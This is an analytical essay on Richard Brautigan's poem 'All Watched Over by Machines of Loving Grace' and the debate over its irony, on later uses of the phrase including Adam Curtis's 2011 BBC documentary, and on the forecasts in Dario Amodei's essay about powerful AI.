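# Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and the Richard Brautigan poem behind its title

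## Brautigan's 1967 poem and the dispute over its irony

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay on how AI could improve the world. The title comes from "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", a 1967 poem by the American writer Richard Brautigan. The film-maker Adam Curtis had used the poem's full title for a BBC documentary series in 2011. Some readers take the poem as sincerely hopeful and others read it as satire, which raises the question of whether anyone can borrow the phrase in earnest without missing a joke.

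Brautigan (1935–1984) moved to San Francisco in 1958 and befriended the poets there. His novel *Trout Fishing in America* (1967) made him a cult figure of the hippie years. The poem is 99 words long. Its speaker pictures a meadow, then a forest, then a natural order in which animals and computers live side by side, people no longer work, and machines look after everyone.

### Caltech and the Communication Company

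In January 1967 Brautigan spent ten days as poet-in-residence at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena with Andrew Hoyem, another San Francisco poet. John F. Crawford, the English instructor who arranged the visit, described its first days in *Poets in Transit* as "a mutual zoo", with poets and students peering at each other. The poets sought out scientists and their tools, and Crawford found them at times "awed and discomfitted" by science and the power of technology. They met the physicist Richard Feynman, who talked with them about beautiful formulae. The student newspaper, California Tech (1967), reported that almost no other faculty came to hear them, and quoted students' opinions of the pair, including "They look like cops, man."

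Brautigan's own record of the stay is a less reverent four-line poem, *At the California Institute of Technology* (1968), which he wrote there on 24 January. The speaker does not care how "God-damn smart" the people are; he is bored, and it has rained all day.

Erik Davis (2026), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a newsletter essay that shares its title with Amodei's, says Brautigan wrote the machine poem at Caltech too, and others have repeated the claim. The setting fits, but there is little evidence. American Dust's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, part of an online bibliography of Brautigan's work, gives dates and places that link other poems to the trip, but gives neither for this one. Crawford and the student newspaper do not mention it. The wider claim that Brautigan wrote the whole collection at Caltech is wrong, since one of its poems had appeared in a magazine by early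 1961 and another dates from March 1967.

The first printing came from the Communication Company, a small mimeograph press in San Francisco that the novelist and poet Chester Anderson ran with Claude Hayward. The press worked for the Diggers, a street-theatre and activist group that gave away food, goods and printed matter in the Haight-Ashbury district. Carlson (2012), in *Outrageous Pamphleteers*, calls the relationship symbiotic and describes the press as the Diggers' "outreach and information ministry". It printed broadsides, single sheets with text on one side, on a Gestetner, an office duplicator that pushes ink through a typed stencil. People handed out the sheets on the street. Hayward, quoted in Arthur Magazine's *The Diggers Papers No. 32*, said this worked because the reader "trusted the source", who was "another freaky looking hippie". Some sheets were purely practical, such as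 one of Brautigan's own from the same spring that urges anybody who might have venereal disease to see a doctor.

In April 1967 the press published a stapled collection of thirty-two poems named after this poem, with yellow covers and a photograph of Brautigan at a basement window. A supporter named Doss helped pay for both the broadside and the booklet, according to Docs Populi's *Cranking it out Old*. The printed notice inside gives the edition as 1,500 copies, none for sale, but Hayward later remembered 500. Another story claims that a group of writers and artists printed the book at the *San Francisco Chronicle* during a strike. Hayward flatly denied this, saying it was printed at the Communication Company's own premises with no more than three cases of paper.

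Brautigan kept the copyright but allowed anyone to reprint the poems in magazines, books and newspapers "if they are given away free". In 1968 he included all thirty-two in a commercial book, *The Pill versus the Springhill Mine Disaster*, and the success of *Trout Fishing in America* brought the book readers. That August the Diggers included the poem in *The Digger Papers*, a pamphlet that also appeared as an issue of the satirical magazine *The Realist*, and they gave away another 40,000 copies. It became Brautigan's most reprinted poem. A journal of the American Society for Cybernetics printed it in 1986, and New York State used it in a school English exam in 2002.

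### What "cybernetic" meant

Brautigan uses one odd word, "cybernetic", three times in the poem. Cybernetics is the postwar study of control and communication through feedback in machines and living things. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in the 1940s, after the Greek word for steersman. In a feedback loop, the results of a system's actions guide what it does next. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the setting and switches the heater on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. Sweating regulates body temperature in the same way. Deer and grass form a slower loop, in which more deer leave less grass and less grass feeds fewer deer.

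Engineers liked cybernetics because it let them build self-correcting machines, and because the same mathematics applied to gun sights, factories and offices. Davis describes it as the common language of postwar technocracy. Hippies instead took from it the idea that no creature makes sense apart from its surroundings, because every part of a loop acts on every other part. People who had reached this idea through Zen or LSD could now hear it from scientists. Davis points to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who wrote of "the pattern that connects", to Alan Watts, who brought cybernetics into *The Way of Zen*, and to the Haight-Ashbury newspaper *The Oracle*. Ecology and cybernetics had separate origins, but by the 1960s each was borrowing from the other.

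Before Brautigan put it next to "meadow", the word "cybernetic" already suggested both a system whose parts adjust to each other with nobody in charge and one regulated to a target that somebody has set. Much of the later argument about the poem is over which of these a reader sees.

### Meadow, forest, ecology

Each of the three stanzas is a single sentence that begins "I like to think". In ordinary English, that phrase often softens a claim. Someone who says "I like to think I'm patient" is not quite claiming to be patient. Brautigan follows the phrase with "of", which brings it closer to "I enjoy picturing". In either sense, the speaker is describing a daydream and never asserts that the machine paradise exists or is coming.

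The poem begins with a meadow where mammals and computers live in "mutually programming harmony", a feedback loop in which each programs the other. Brautigan compares this harmony to water touching sky, a simile that fits both the sincere and the ironic reading. Water and sky are linked by evaporation and rain in a cycle that balances itself, but they only seem to touch at the horizon.

In the forest of "pines and electronics", deer stroll past computers as if the machines were flowers with "spinning blossoms". The blossoms are probably reels of magnetic tape, which turned in plain view on the computers of the day. The stanza persuades mainly by pairing the deer with the machines. Deer bolt easily, so if these ones stroll, the computers must be harmless or the deer have stopped noticing them. The image is also funny, because a computer in 1967 usually filled a room and needed staff. The second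 printing of the broadside had a photograph of technicians attending one of these huge machines, with simple drawings of animals scattered around it.

The last stanza moves from the meadow and forest to "a cybernetic ecology", a whole system, and uses "we" for the first time. People, who until now have appeared only as mammals, are "free of our labors" and rejoined to nature and to their mammal brothers and sisters. In the meadow, mammals and computers programmed each other. Here every participle describes something done to people, and only the machines act, by watching over them as a shepherd, parent or guardian angel would. "Grace" strengthens the religious suggestion, since in Christian teaching it means God's favour to people who have not earned it. The machines take God's place, and Brautigan gives no reason why they should be loving.

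The poem also has three asides in parentheses. The speaker wants the meadow "the sooner the better!" and the forest "right now, please!", and says of the ecology that "it has to be!" The asides move from a preference to a request to something like a demand that the vision be real. They are the only breaks in the poem's calm, and most of the case for irony rests on them.

### Sincere hope or satire

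Readers agree that the poem's speaker wants the machine paradise, but they disagree about whether Brautigan does. On an ironic reading, the poem is meant to make us doubt that paradise.

Hayward, who printed the poem, read it as sincere. Long afterwards, he recalled being caught by its "magical references to benign machines keeping order" and said it suited "our optimism over the promise of the computer". His recollection is evidence of how a reader understood the poem rather than of what Brautigan intended, but Hayward was among its very first readers and belonged to the circle it was for. The historian Charles Perry, whom American Dust quotes, says that the utopia in which "robots will do all the work" was widespread in the Haight, and names this poem as an example. The critic Steven Moore similarly finds in it "the giddy sense of new possibilities that was in the air back then", and treats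 the collection as the point where Brautigan stopped being the last of the Beats and became the first of the hippie writers.

The historian Theodore Roszak is usually counted on the same side, with good reason, though he doubted the hope the poem expresses. He saw two impulses in the counterculture, a "reversionary" wish to get back to tribe and village and a "technophiliac" faith that advanced technology would put things right. In *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, Roszak (2000) says the poem "captures perfectly" the attempt to have both. He then calls that attempt "as naive as it is idealistic", and elsewhere suspects "an insurmountable hostility" between large-scale technology and the values the counterculture hoped to save. Roszak thinks the poem is sincere but wrong. Even if its hope looks foolish now, that is not evidence that Brautigan was mocking it, though critics of the poem's techno-utopianism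 (the belief that technology can bring about a nearly ideal society) sometimes confuse the two judgements.

James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, read the poem literally. In *Novacene* (2019) he called it an early and "in some ways accurate" picture of an age when humans and intelligent machines would live in peace. He added a motive that Brautigan left out, arguing that humans and machines would cooperate to keep the Earth habitable because both need it to be. The addition is attractive, but it replaces grace with self-interest and reflects Lovelock's forecast more than the poem.

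By 1972, five years after the poem was first printed, an informed reader could already see it as either sincere or ironic. That year Robert Gangewere, who taught English at Carnegie Mellon University, included it in an anthology of writing on the American environment. In his short introduction, he remarks that American poets seldom portray a happy marriage of technology and nature, so this poem's optimism is unusual, "unless the reader detects irony", in which case it joins the main current of American verse, which is against technology. Gangewere leaves that judgment to the reader, although people cite him as reading the poem as ironic.

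That date matters because the easiest explanation of the ironic reading is that later readers brought it with them. In *All Watched Over By Machines Of Loving Grace?*, a post on a university course blog, a student who signs as Jen (2012) thought immediately of *The Matrix*, in which machines farm unconscious humans. The poem's phrase "free of our labors" also fits those humans. Another member of the class felt the same chill at the last line, but when he reread the poem to find the cause, all the words suggested peace and liberation. He concluded that his unease came from living among systems that track people without asking. The Indian poet Vijay Nambisan had made a related point in 2000, writing that being in the computers' care now implies being in their power, and that nobody could write such an innocent poem any more.

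Someone whose phone logs their movements will hear "watched over" differently from someone who had never touched a computer, but readers in 1967 and the years after could also be wary of computers. Beth Lock, who read Brautigan aloud with friends in Idaho in 1974 and loved the poem, remembered that it was easy at the time to imagine computers handing people over to government control. The Communication Company's customers were also used to deadpan humor, so they could have wondered whether the poem was sincere. The University of Delaware Library's *Richard Brautigan and The Diggers* lists Gary Snyder's curse on the men in the Pentagon and a flyer for a benefit dance "in Honor of the CIA" among the company's 1967 broadsides.

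The fullest ironic reading, by Nuno Marques, is much more recent. In the first issue of the Lisbon journal *Messengers from the Stars*, he argues that the poem is science fiction, specifically an ecological dystopia in which machines monitor and control nature. On his account, the structure and tone undercut the utopia and show it to be impossible, which makes the poem a critique of the ecological utopias of the 1960s. The issue's editors, Matek, Serras and colleagues (2016), report in *Our first message from the stars* that Marques also sees the poem as showing that machines are necessary for solving environmental problems. The phrase "watched over" supports his claim about monitoring, and the poem does move from mutual programming to one-way watching. "Dystopia" is harder to support, because nothing goes wrong in the poem, where no deer shies away, nobody objects and there is no victim.

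The remaining question is tone, which depends on the asides. A reader who thinks the poem is mocking can find support in them. "Right now, please!" sounds like a customer talking to a waiter, which is an odd way to ask for a return to nature, and "It has to be!" is what people say when they have run out of reasons. But Brautigan exclaims like this throughout the collection. In one poem he listens to the Mamas and the Papas, announces in capitals that they are great, and gets up to dance with a "Here I go!" Another poem ends on "WOW!" These outbursts are comic, but he is not making fun of the band or of the girl in the second poem. Alongside them, the first two asides sound like his usual enthusiasm. Only the third, "It has to be!", makes a claim about the world, and it sounds more like need than confidence. A sincere speaker could say it if he thought the alternatives were bad enough, but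 he would be a troubled one.

The other poems also help explain the vocabulary. In "It's Raining in Love", rain is somewhere "programming flowers" and keeping snails happy, so Brautigan could treat programming as something gentle and natural. Yet a few lines earlier, the speaker complains that when he likes a girl he starts to "examine, evaluate, compute" his own words and gets a little creepy. "Comets" refers to "the grace of oceans and galaxies" without apparent irony. In a poem about a laundromat, which Brautigan says he found on a paper bag, somebody puts clothes into an empty washing machine because "It was lonely." Printing that line suggests he could feel tenderness towards a machine, though he is also obviously having fun.

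Steven E. Jones, a professor of digital humanities, comes closest to describing this mixture. In *Against Technology* (2006) he calls Brautigan's use of religious language "at once ironic and deliberately naive", which he considers common among hippies. Other critics also describe the simplicity as deliberate. Robert Kern had already written of Brautigan's "Poetics of Primitivism", a studied plainness meant not to look like literature, and Davis sees a playful naivety that more or less hides satire, lust, anger or despair. If the simplicity is a technique, it cannot by itself show whether this poem is ironic, because Brautigan uses it for love poems and jokes alike. Carlos Seligo of Stanford makes a bolder claim, that the irony is "as subtle and complex" as the mixed metaphors, which he says are always doing at least three things at once. The water and sky show that he is right about the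 metaphors, but a metaphor can have several meanings without being ironic. A reader would still need some sign that Brautigan preferred one of those meanings to the hope on the surface.

Jones also suggests, relying less on tone, that the poem may celebrate the mimeograph that printed it, which let people with little money print what they liked. Davis agrees that one of the loving machines "should be seen as" the Gestetner. The wording does not require this reading, since the poem mentions computers and not duplicators, but the reading fits the occasion. The people who handed out these sheets had a machine to do the work and gave the results away free, so the promise of abundance without labour was partly true for their readers. That is hard to reconcile with reading the poem as a plain satire on the idea that machines might be kind.

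On balance, the text and the circumstances favour reading the poem as a sincere wish, though its comedy and the strain in "it has to be!" show that Brautigan knew how unlikely it was. He does not seem to have explained the poem. American Dust quotes his friends, his publisher and his critics at length but includes no comment from him on its meaning, though he may have made one in an interview. He did choose it as the title poem of the collection, let the Diggers reprint it, and read it aloud for a 1970 album, in a recording that later aired on television.

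## Earlier uses of the phrase and Adam Curtis's 2011 documentary

Five years after the poem's first printing, a group of computer enthusiasts in Berkeley, California, named themselves after it. Brock (2017) reproduces their 1972 flyer in *An Early Door to Cyberspace*. "We are Loving Grace Cybernetics," they wrote, and promised to use the computer to serve the community through "a sort of super bulletin board" called Community Memory.

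The first terminal went into Leopold's Records, a student-run shop in Berkeley, in 1973, next to an ordinary bulletin board where musicians left their cards. A phone line connected it to a donated mainframe in San Francisco, and anyone who walked in could type a notice or search other people's. Doub (2016), in *Community Memory*, calls it the first public computer bulletin board. The founders had expected the shop's customers to dislike computers, which then belonged mostly to governments, universities and rich companies, but people quickly took to the terminal. They looked for apartments, music lessons and decent bagels, and somebody posted in the voice of Dr Benway, a character from William S. Burroughs's novels. The project lasted in various forms until 1992.

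*Open Collective Memory Systems*, an article from the late 1970s, sets out the hope behind Community Memory. It criticises most programs for leading people through routines that somebody else has fixed. Community Memory let users invent the categories for their own notices, and no central authority edited or censored them. The author calls such systems "potent tools of anarchy", by which he means self-organisation rather than disorder. He also warns that a jealous rival could fill a yoga teacher's public file with lies under false names, so users would need new customs and perhaps sanctions. The trial served at most 150 people a day, which was enough to show that strangers could find each other through a shared computer, but too few to test his larger hope that such systems might transform society.

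John Markoff, a technology reporter for *The New York Times*, also used the phrase hopefully in the title of his 2015 book, *Machines of Loving Grace*. The book is a history of the rivalry between engineers who build machines to replace people and those who build machines to assist them. Markoff thought designers could still choose between the two. Adam Curtis had already used the poem's full title in 2011 for a documentary attacking the kind of hope that had inspired Loving Grace Cybernetics.

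### The dream of a world without power

Curtis is a BBC journalist who makes documentaries from archive film and pop music and narrates them in a calm voice. BBC Two showed *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* in three hour-long parts between 23 May and 6 June 2011. In it, he argues that computers have failed to liberate people and have instead distorted and simplified how people see the world.

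Curtis is less interested in the machines than in an idea that spread with them, that an economy, a forest or a society is a network whose parts adjust to each other through feedback until the whole is stable, with nobody in charge. He told The Register, in *Adam Curtis* (2011), that this is "fine as an engineering concept". It is a poor model of society because it leaves out power. Anyone who thinks in terms of equal nodes stops asking who owns the network or who gains from keeping it stable, which suits the people who already hold power. Curtis said he grew suspicious because everyone since the 1990s had been talking about connection and the end of hierarchy, yet power seemed to him more concentrated than before. His interviewer, who had worked on the series as associate producer, did not press him on any of this.

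### The three episodes

*Love and Power*, the first episode, is about the economy. It starts with the novelist Ayn Rand, who preached heroic selfishness and had admirers across Silicon Valley, some of whom named their companies and children after her. Curtis says these entrepreneurs expected computer networks to let everyone live like a Rand hero, with order emerging by itself. The episode features Loren Carpenter, a computer engineer who once gave an audience paddles, red on one side and green on the other, without saying what they were for. *TV review* (Day, 2011) describes how the crowd worked out that they could combine their colours to move two bats and play computer tennis on a screen. Carpenter saw this as a society organising itself, although everyone in the room wanted to hit the same ball and somebody else had designed the game.

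Curtis then turns to Alan Greenspan, who had belonged to Rand's circle when he was young. As head of the US central bank, Greenspan told the new president, Bill Clinton, that the deficit was too large for the social reforms he had promised. He advised Clinton to cut spending and rely on the markets, with computers to predict and spread the risk. By 1996 profits were rising but productivity was not, and Greenspan feared a bubble. When he said so, politicians attacked him, and he decided that the new economy must have produced productivity gains that were missing from his figures. Curtis follows the money through the Asian crash of 1997 to the crash of 2008. In his closing narration, which Maria Popova (2012) transcribed for her website The Marginalian, he says that people who expected to control their own destinies now feel like "helpless components in a global system".

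The second episode, *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts*, is about nature. In the opening narration, Curtis says that the botanist Arthur Tansley dreamed he had shot his wife, and went to Vienna in 1922 to have Freud analyse him. Tansley took from Freud the idea that the brain is an electrical network, and applied it to plants and animals. He described them as circuits of flowing energy, which he called ecosystems, and said that they tend to return to balance after a disturbance. Later the ecologist Howard Odum built electronic networks to imitate ecosystems, and his brother Eugene extended the theory to the whole of ecology. The BBC's summary, which the historian of ecology Peder Anker (2011) posted with *My Interview in Adam Curtis' BBC TV Documentary*, describes the self-regulating ecosystem as "actually a machine fantasy".

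Curtis's main example of what happens when people live by this fantasy is the American communes of the 1960s. Their members had given up on politics. They saw themselves as nodes in a network, did without leaders and relied on feedback within the group to keep the peace. Many lived in Buckminster Fuller's geodesic domes, in which many weak parts make a strong shell. The communes fell apart within a few years. Forceful members bullied weaker ones, who could not band together to stop it because the rules forbade formal power.

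Meanwhile the science was failing too. Field studies showed that the numbers of wolves and elk had fluctuated wildly over the centuries. When the ecologist George Van Dyne put a large amount of real data into a computer model of a grassland, the model did not stabilise. The Odums' version had stabilised because they had left so much out. Curtis ends with the uprisings that began in 2003. People organised them over the internet without leaders, and they mostly gave way to the old corruption. He concludes that networks are good at organising a rebellion but offer "no ideas as to what comes next".

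*The Monkey in the Machine and the Machine in the Monkey* is about the belief that people are machines run by their genes. The biologist William Hamilton had explained self-sacrifice by showing that a gene can spread even when its carrier dies, if the death saves relatives who carry copies of it. George Price, an American chemist, extended Hamilton's mathematics to murder, war and spite. Horrified by what he had found, Price converted to Christianity and gave his possessions to the homeless. He came to believe he had done them more harm than good, and killed himself. Richard Dawkins later made the theory famous.

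Curtis intercuts this story with the history of Congo and Rwanda, from the Belgian myth that Tutsis were a superior race to the genocide of 1994 and the wars over minerals used in computers. He argues that Westerners who had tried and failed to improve the world found comfort in a theory that people are helpless machines. He does not say that genetics caused the killing. Chris Darke, who interviewed him for Film Comment in September 2011, thought he sensed rage in this episode. Curtis said it was not really angry. He said he believed in progress and wanted to attack the habit of using Congo as an excuse for giving up on it.

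### Brautigan's voice in the second episode

Curtis introduces the poem while telling the story of the communes and the early networked computers. A recording of Brautigan reading it, from his 1970 album, plays over a rapid series of archive images. Ben Sachs, writing in the *Chicago Reader*, thought the voice and the slow orchestral music dominated the sequence, however frantic the pictures became.

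The documentary changes what the poem's words mean. The speaker wants to bring together nature and computers, which the poem treats as separate. But Curtis has just explained that the 1960s idea of a balanced, self-regulating nature was modelled on a machine. If he is right, people "joined back to nature" in a "cybernetic ecology" would be joining a machine-like system, and "mutually programming harmony" would describe only the computers in the meadow. "Free of our labors" also sounds different to viewers who are about to watch the collapse of communes where people had no bosses but some members still bullied others.

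The last line fits the argument less neatly, because Curtis is attacking the dream of a system with nobody in charge, and Brautigan's machines are in charge. The communes had no such guardian. Curtis could answer that somebody always watches over a network that seems to run itself, and that the dreamers overlooked this. That would be a good use of the line, but the idea is about networks in 2011, and Brautigan doesn't express it.

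Curtis's argument depends on the poem being sincere, though critics disagree about whether Brautigan meant it ironically. Curtis uses it as evidence that the counterculture longed for a union of nature and computers. A parody would be evidence against this, because it would show that somebody in San Francisco had seen through the dream in 1967. Norm Friesen, who posted the clip online beside the text of the poem, calls it "a rich record" of what new technologies can evoke, and Curtis treats it the same way. The irony comes from the contrast between the lovely voice and the story around it. Rick Poynor heard it this way in Design Observer's *A Dream World Made by Machines* (2011). He thought the title perfectly chosen and the conclusions melancholy, but still believed that Brautigan could not wait for his electronic paradise to arrive.

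Another sequence suggests that Curtis can use lyrical material sincerely in a critical film. In the first episode he slows down footage of Monica Lewinsky gazing at Clinton in a crowd and plays Leonard Cohen's "Suzanne" over it. When Darke asked about this, Curtis said it "wasn't ironic". Other journalists had decided the two were not in love, he said, and he had decided to take it seriously. He was not talking about Brautigan, but the reading of his poem works in much the same way, letting viewers feel the dream's appeal even as Curtis tells them it was false.

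### Praise, objections and replies

The documentary drew 1.6 million viewers, by Curtis's count, and many reviewers loved it. Poynor watched the first episode twice and admired the editing as much as the argument. Day found the series "riveting", but thought Brautigan a dreadful writer with one good title. Popova recommended it as a primer but thought it "wrong on many counts", partly because Curtis neglects what networks do well, such as pooling knowledge. She also noted that Brautigan had given his poems away, while almost nobody outside Britain could watch the documentary legally.

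Curtis grants part of Popova's objection. In *Dancing and cibernetics*, an interview for the Reina Sofía museum's radio station (2018), he says that social media were brilliant at bringing the Occupy protesters together in the years after 2008. He thinks the protesters went wrong when they expected the same feedback to tell them what kind of society to build. By that standard, Community Memory worked at least when it connected people for practical purposes, such as finding a drummer.

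The most common complaint is about Curtis's method. A reviewer for The Conversation, in *‘All Watched Over’ tells us information isn’t power, technology isn’t freedom*, found it easy to get absorbed in the style while the "hypnotic narration" smoothed over the rough spots. John Preston of *The Daily Telegraph* saw flashes of brilliance but complained of an "infuriating glibness" as the connections grew more strained. The *New Statesman* had already accused Curtis of using images and music in place of rational argument. Darke, in the profile that accompanied his interview, replied that it was absurd to object when a film-maker tells a story with pictures and sound. He is right, but the critics were worried more specifically that viewers may not notice when a confident voice, speaking over a good song, says one thing led to another without showing how.

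Curtis defended his method to the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist in *In Conversation with Adam Curtis, Part II* (2012), saying that "the facts are true" and that he then builds an argument on top of them. He told Darke that he tells a story and offers an interpretation at the beginning and the end, which viewers are free to reject. This is a fair description of the films, but Curtis is defending a part of them that the critics were not attacking. Even if Tansley did get the idea of the ecosystem from Freud, as Curtis says, the story about the dream does not show that ecosystems are a fantasy, because a scientist can get a true idea from a strange place. The evidence against natural balance comes from the elk and the grassland model, and even that counts against a fixed equilibrium rather than against feedback in nature. But the dream is far more memorable, and a viewer could easily think that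 it had settled the matter.

Curtis's choice of Rand raises a similar doubt. Day thought the free-market ideology more likely came from the Mont Pelerin Society, which the economist Friedrich Hayek founded in 1947 to promote free markets. Curtis told Darke that the real connection was Silicon Valley's love of Rand, but he also said, "to be brutal, Ayn Rand's a great story". A love affair that breaks up a circle of strict rationalists makes better television than a society of economists, but that is weak evidence that Rand had more influence on the Federal Reserve.

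Jennings (2011) reviewed the documentary for the anarchist paper *Freedom* in *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace, by Adam Curtis, BBC2*. He thought Curtis had identified "extremely pertinent critiques" of the idea that networks regulate themselves. Although the film is about how people overlook power, he objected that it makes history depend on the thoughts of a few flawed geniuses and leaves out the institutions and vested interests that decide which ideas catch on.

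Curtis seems to enjoy the arguments. After he set out his case against the ecosystem in *The Observer*, people attacked him on Twitter. He responded in an interview by comparing Twitter to socialist realism under Stalin, and they attacked him again. "My job is to provoke," he told Obrist. He has also changed some of his positions. In CounterPunch's *Can't Get You Out of My Head* (2021), an interviewer told him that his latest series contradicted his earlier claims about computers taking over our lives. Curtis answered that he is a journalist who changes his mind as he finds things out, and that the fear of manipulation by social media had become "overblown hysteria".

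Jennings also objects that Curtis's narration constantly reports what "we" believe without saying who "we" are or how he knows. Andrew Anthony made the same point in *The Observer*, saying he did not remember having the faith in permanent stability that Curtis attributes to everyone. Curtis likewise presents the poem's daydream as the belief of a whole generation, though Brautigan's "I like to think" commits only the speaker. Some people in the Haight did share it, as did the founders of Loving Grace Cybernetics, but one poem cannot show how many others did.

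## What Amodei's essay predicts and how it argues

Unlike Brautigan's speaker, Amodei tries to say how and when a machine paradise would come about. He considers what the world might look like five to ten years after very capable AI arrives, "if everything goes right", covering biology, neuroscience, poverty, governance and work. He calls his predictions guesses and expects to get many details wrong, but he includes the details because he thinks a concrete vision advances a discussion more than a heavily hedged one.

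### Powerful AI

Amodei finds the usual term, artificial general intelligence, imprecise, so he writes of "powerful AI" and defines it by a list of properties. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It can use everything a person working remotely can, including video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, more skillfully than the most capable humans. It has no body but can operate robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. It can work on its own on tasks that take weeks, asking for clarification when necessary.

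Amodei also assumes that the computers used to train the model can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together. He summarizes the full definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number of copies matters as much as their intelligence, because much of his argument depends on pursuing many projects at once. He reused the definition unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), his companion essay on the risks.

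Amodei says such a system could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. He assumes, without trying to prove it, that one will arrive reasonably soon, and his predictions cover the five to ten years after that.

### What more intelligence can speed up

Amodei thinks two predictions about a system like this are wrong. One is that it will transform the world within days, as it improves itself and solves every scientific and engineering problem. The other is that it will change very little, because laws, habits and missing data already hold progress back. He uses an idea from economics to explain why he disagrees. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Similarly, he wants people to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

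He names five things that can hold a project up however clever the people or machines working on it are:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- **Data.** Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test, and smarter physicists would still need a bigger accelerator.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power buys only a slightly longer forecast.
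- **Human constraints.** These include clinical trial rules, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei also counts harmful shortcuts that a well-behaved AI would refuse to take.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Together these limits rule out an overnight transformation, but most of them loosen with time. AI could develop cell experiments that replace slow animal ones, help build the accelerator, or help redesign clinical trials. Only the physical laws are absolute. Amodei therefore expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first and to get around more of the obstacles over time.

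Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI, which people who expect a sudden transformation usually rely on for their case. He thinks this will probably happen but will matter less than they imagine, because an even smarter system would still have to wait for cells to grow. This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for mathematics or software, where most of the work happens inside a computer and few of the five limits matter much.

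### The compressed 21st century

Biology is Amodei's main and most careful example. He has worked in the field, and he acknowledges that the mathematicians and computer scientists who moved into it over the past 30 years had less effect than they had hoped. They mostly offered better analysis of existing data, whereas Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them and invents new methods.

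His central claim is that a few discoveries drive most of the progress in biology, by his estimate more than half. He estimates that biologists make perhaps one such discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things. Examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come years earlier, and many came from small, scrappy projects. Most do not depend on one another, so a large enough workforce could pursue them all at once.

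This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. The same people may keep succeeding because early success brings money and good students. CRISPR is also a weaker example than Amodei suggests. He says scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. But in the 1980s they had noticed only an odd pattern of repeated DNA. They worked out that it belonged to an immune system in the 2000s, when databases held enough virus DNA to compare it with. Part of the delay was therefore a wait for data, which Amodei himself lists as a limit on what intelligence can do.

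If the tenfold rate holds, biologists would get 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the average rate is at least as high in the first case. The longer period matters because it leaves time for several rounds of experiments. More copies of an AI can follow more lines of research at once, but they cannot make a mouse age faster, and the results of one experiment are needed to design the next.

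Amodei argues that clinical trials, the obvious difficulty, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge study to separate its effect from chance, while a very effective drug needs only a smaller one. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two might have been enough. He estimates a delay of about a year per drug. He is right that more effective drugs need smaller trials, but COVID is a favourable example, because in a pandemic many volunteers are exposed to the virus within months. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait to see who develops the disease, however well the drug works. Amodei recognises this problem for ageing, where he hopes for reliable early measurements that could stand in for the final result, but he would need them for many other conditions too.

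Amodei's predictions include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, curing most genetic disease and preventing Alzheimer's, though he doubts existing damage would be easy to reverse. He says a 95% reduction in cancer deaths and new cases seems possible, noting that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, a century of progress would cut the death rate by 87%, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. To reach his figure, AI would therefore have to beat the trend, perhaps through the drugs he imagines that would catch tumours before they grow.

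The most radical forecast is a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. As he acknowledges, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, often in childhood. Another doubling would require slowing ageing. He has some direct evidence that this is possible, since drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, but he mostly assumes that the trend will continue even though its cause would be different. He also notes that nobody could confirm the doubling within ten years.

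### Less confident forecasts

Amodei is less confident where the obstacles are more human, but he is nearly as sure about neuroscience as about the rest of biology, and again predicts 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He guesses that this would probably bring cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, although he says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. He expects help from new drugs, finer tools for recording and altering neurons, and behavioural support such as an AI coach. He also expects AI research itself to help explain the brain. Researchers studying artificial networks found a computational mechanism that others later found in mice, and experiments on artificial networks don't require surgery on animals. He is "very uncertain" about conditions such as psychopathy, in which parts of the brain may have been different from the start.

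Amodei treats health and economic growth in poor countries separately. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, partly because campaigns have already eliminated smallpox and nearly eliminated polio. In his "dream scenario" for the economy, developing countries grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions, as in the East Asian economies that sustained about 10%, and half from the spread of new technology.

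Amodei's income projections are optimistic even at the growth rate he imagines. He says such growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, income would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Reaching roughly China's level would therefore take the whole decade, and longer if the population grows. He adds that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake the present US level of about $75,000. A country would have to start at around $12,000 to do that in ten years. India, at about $2,500 when he wrote, would reach $15,500.

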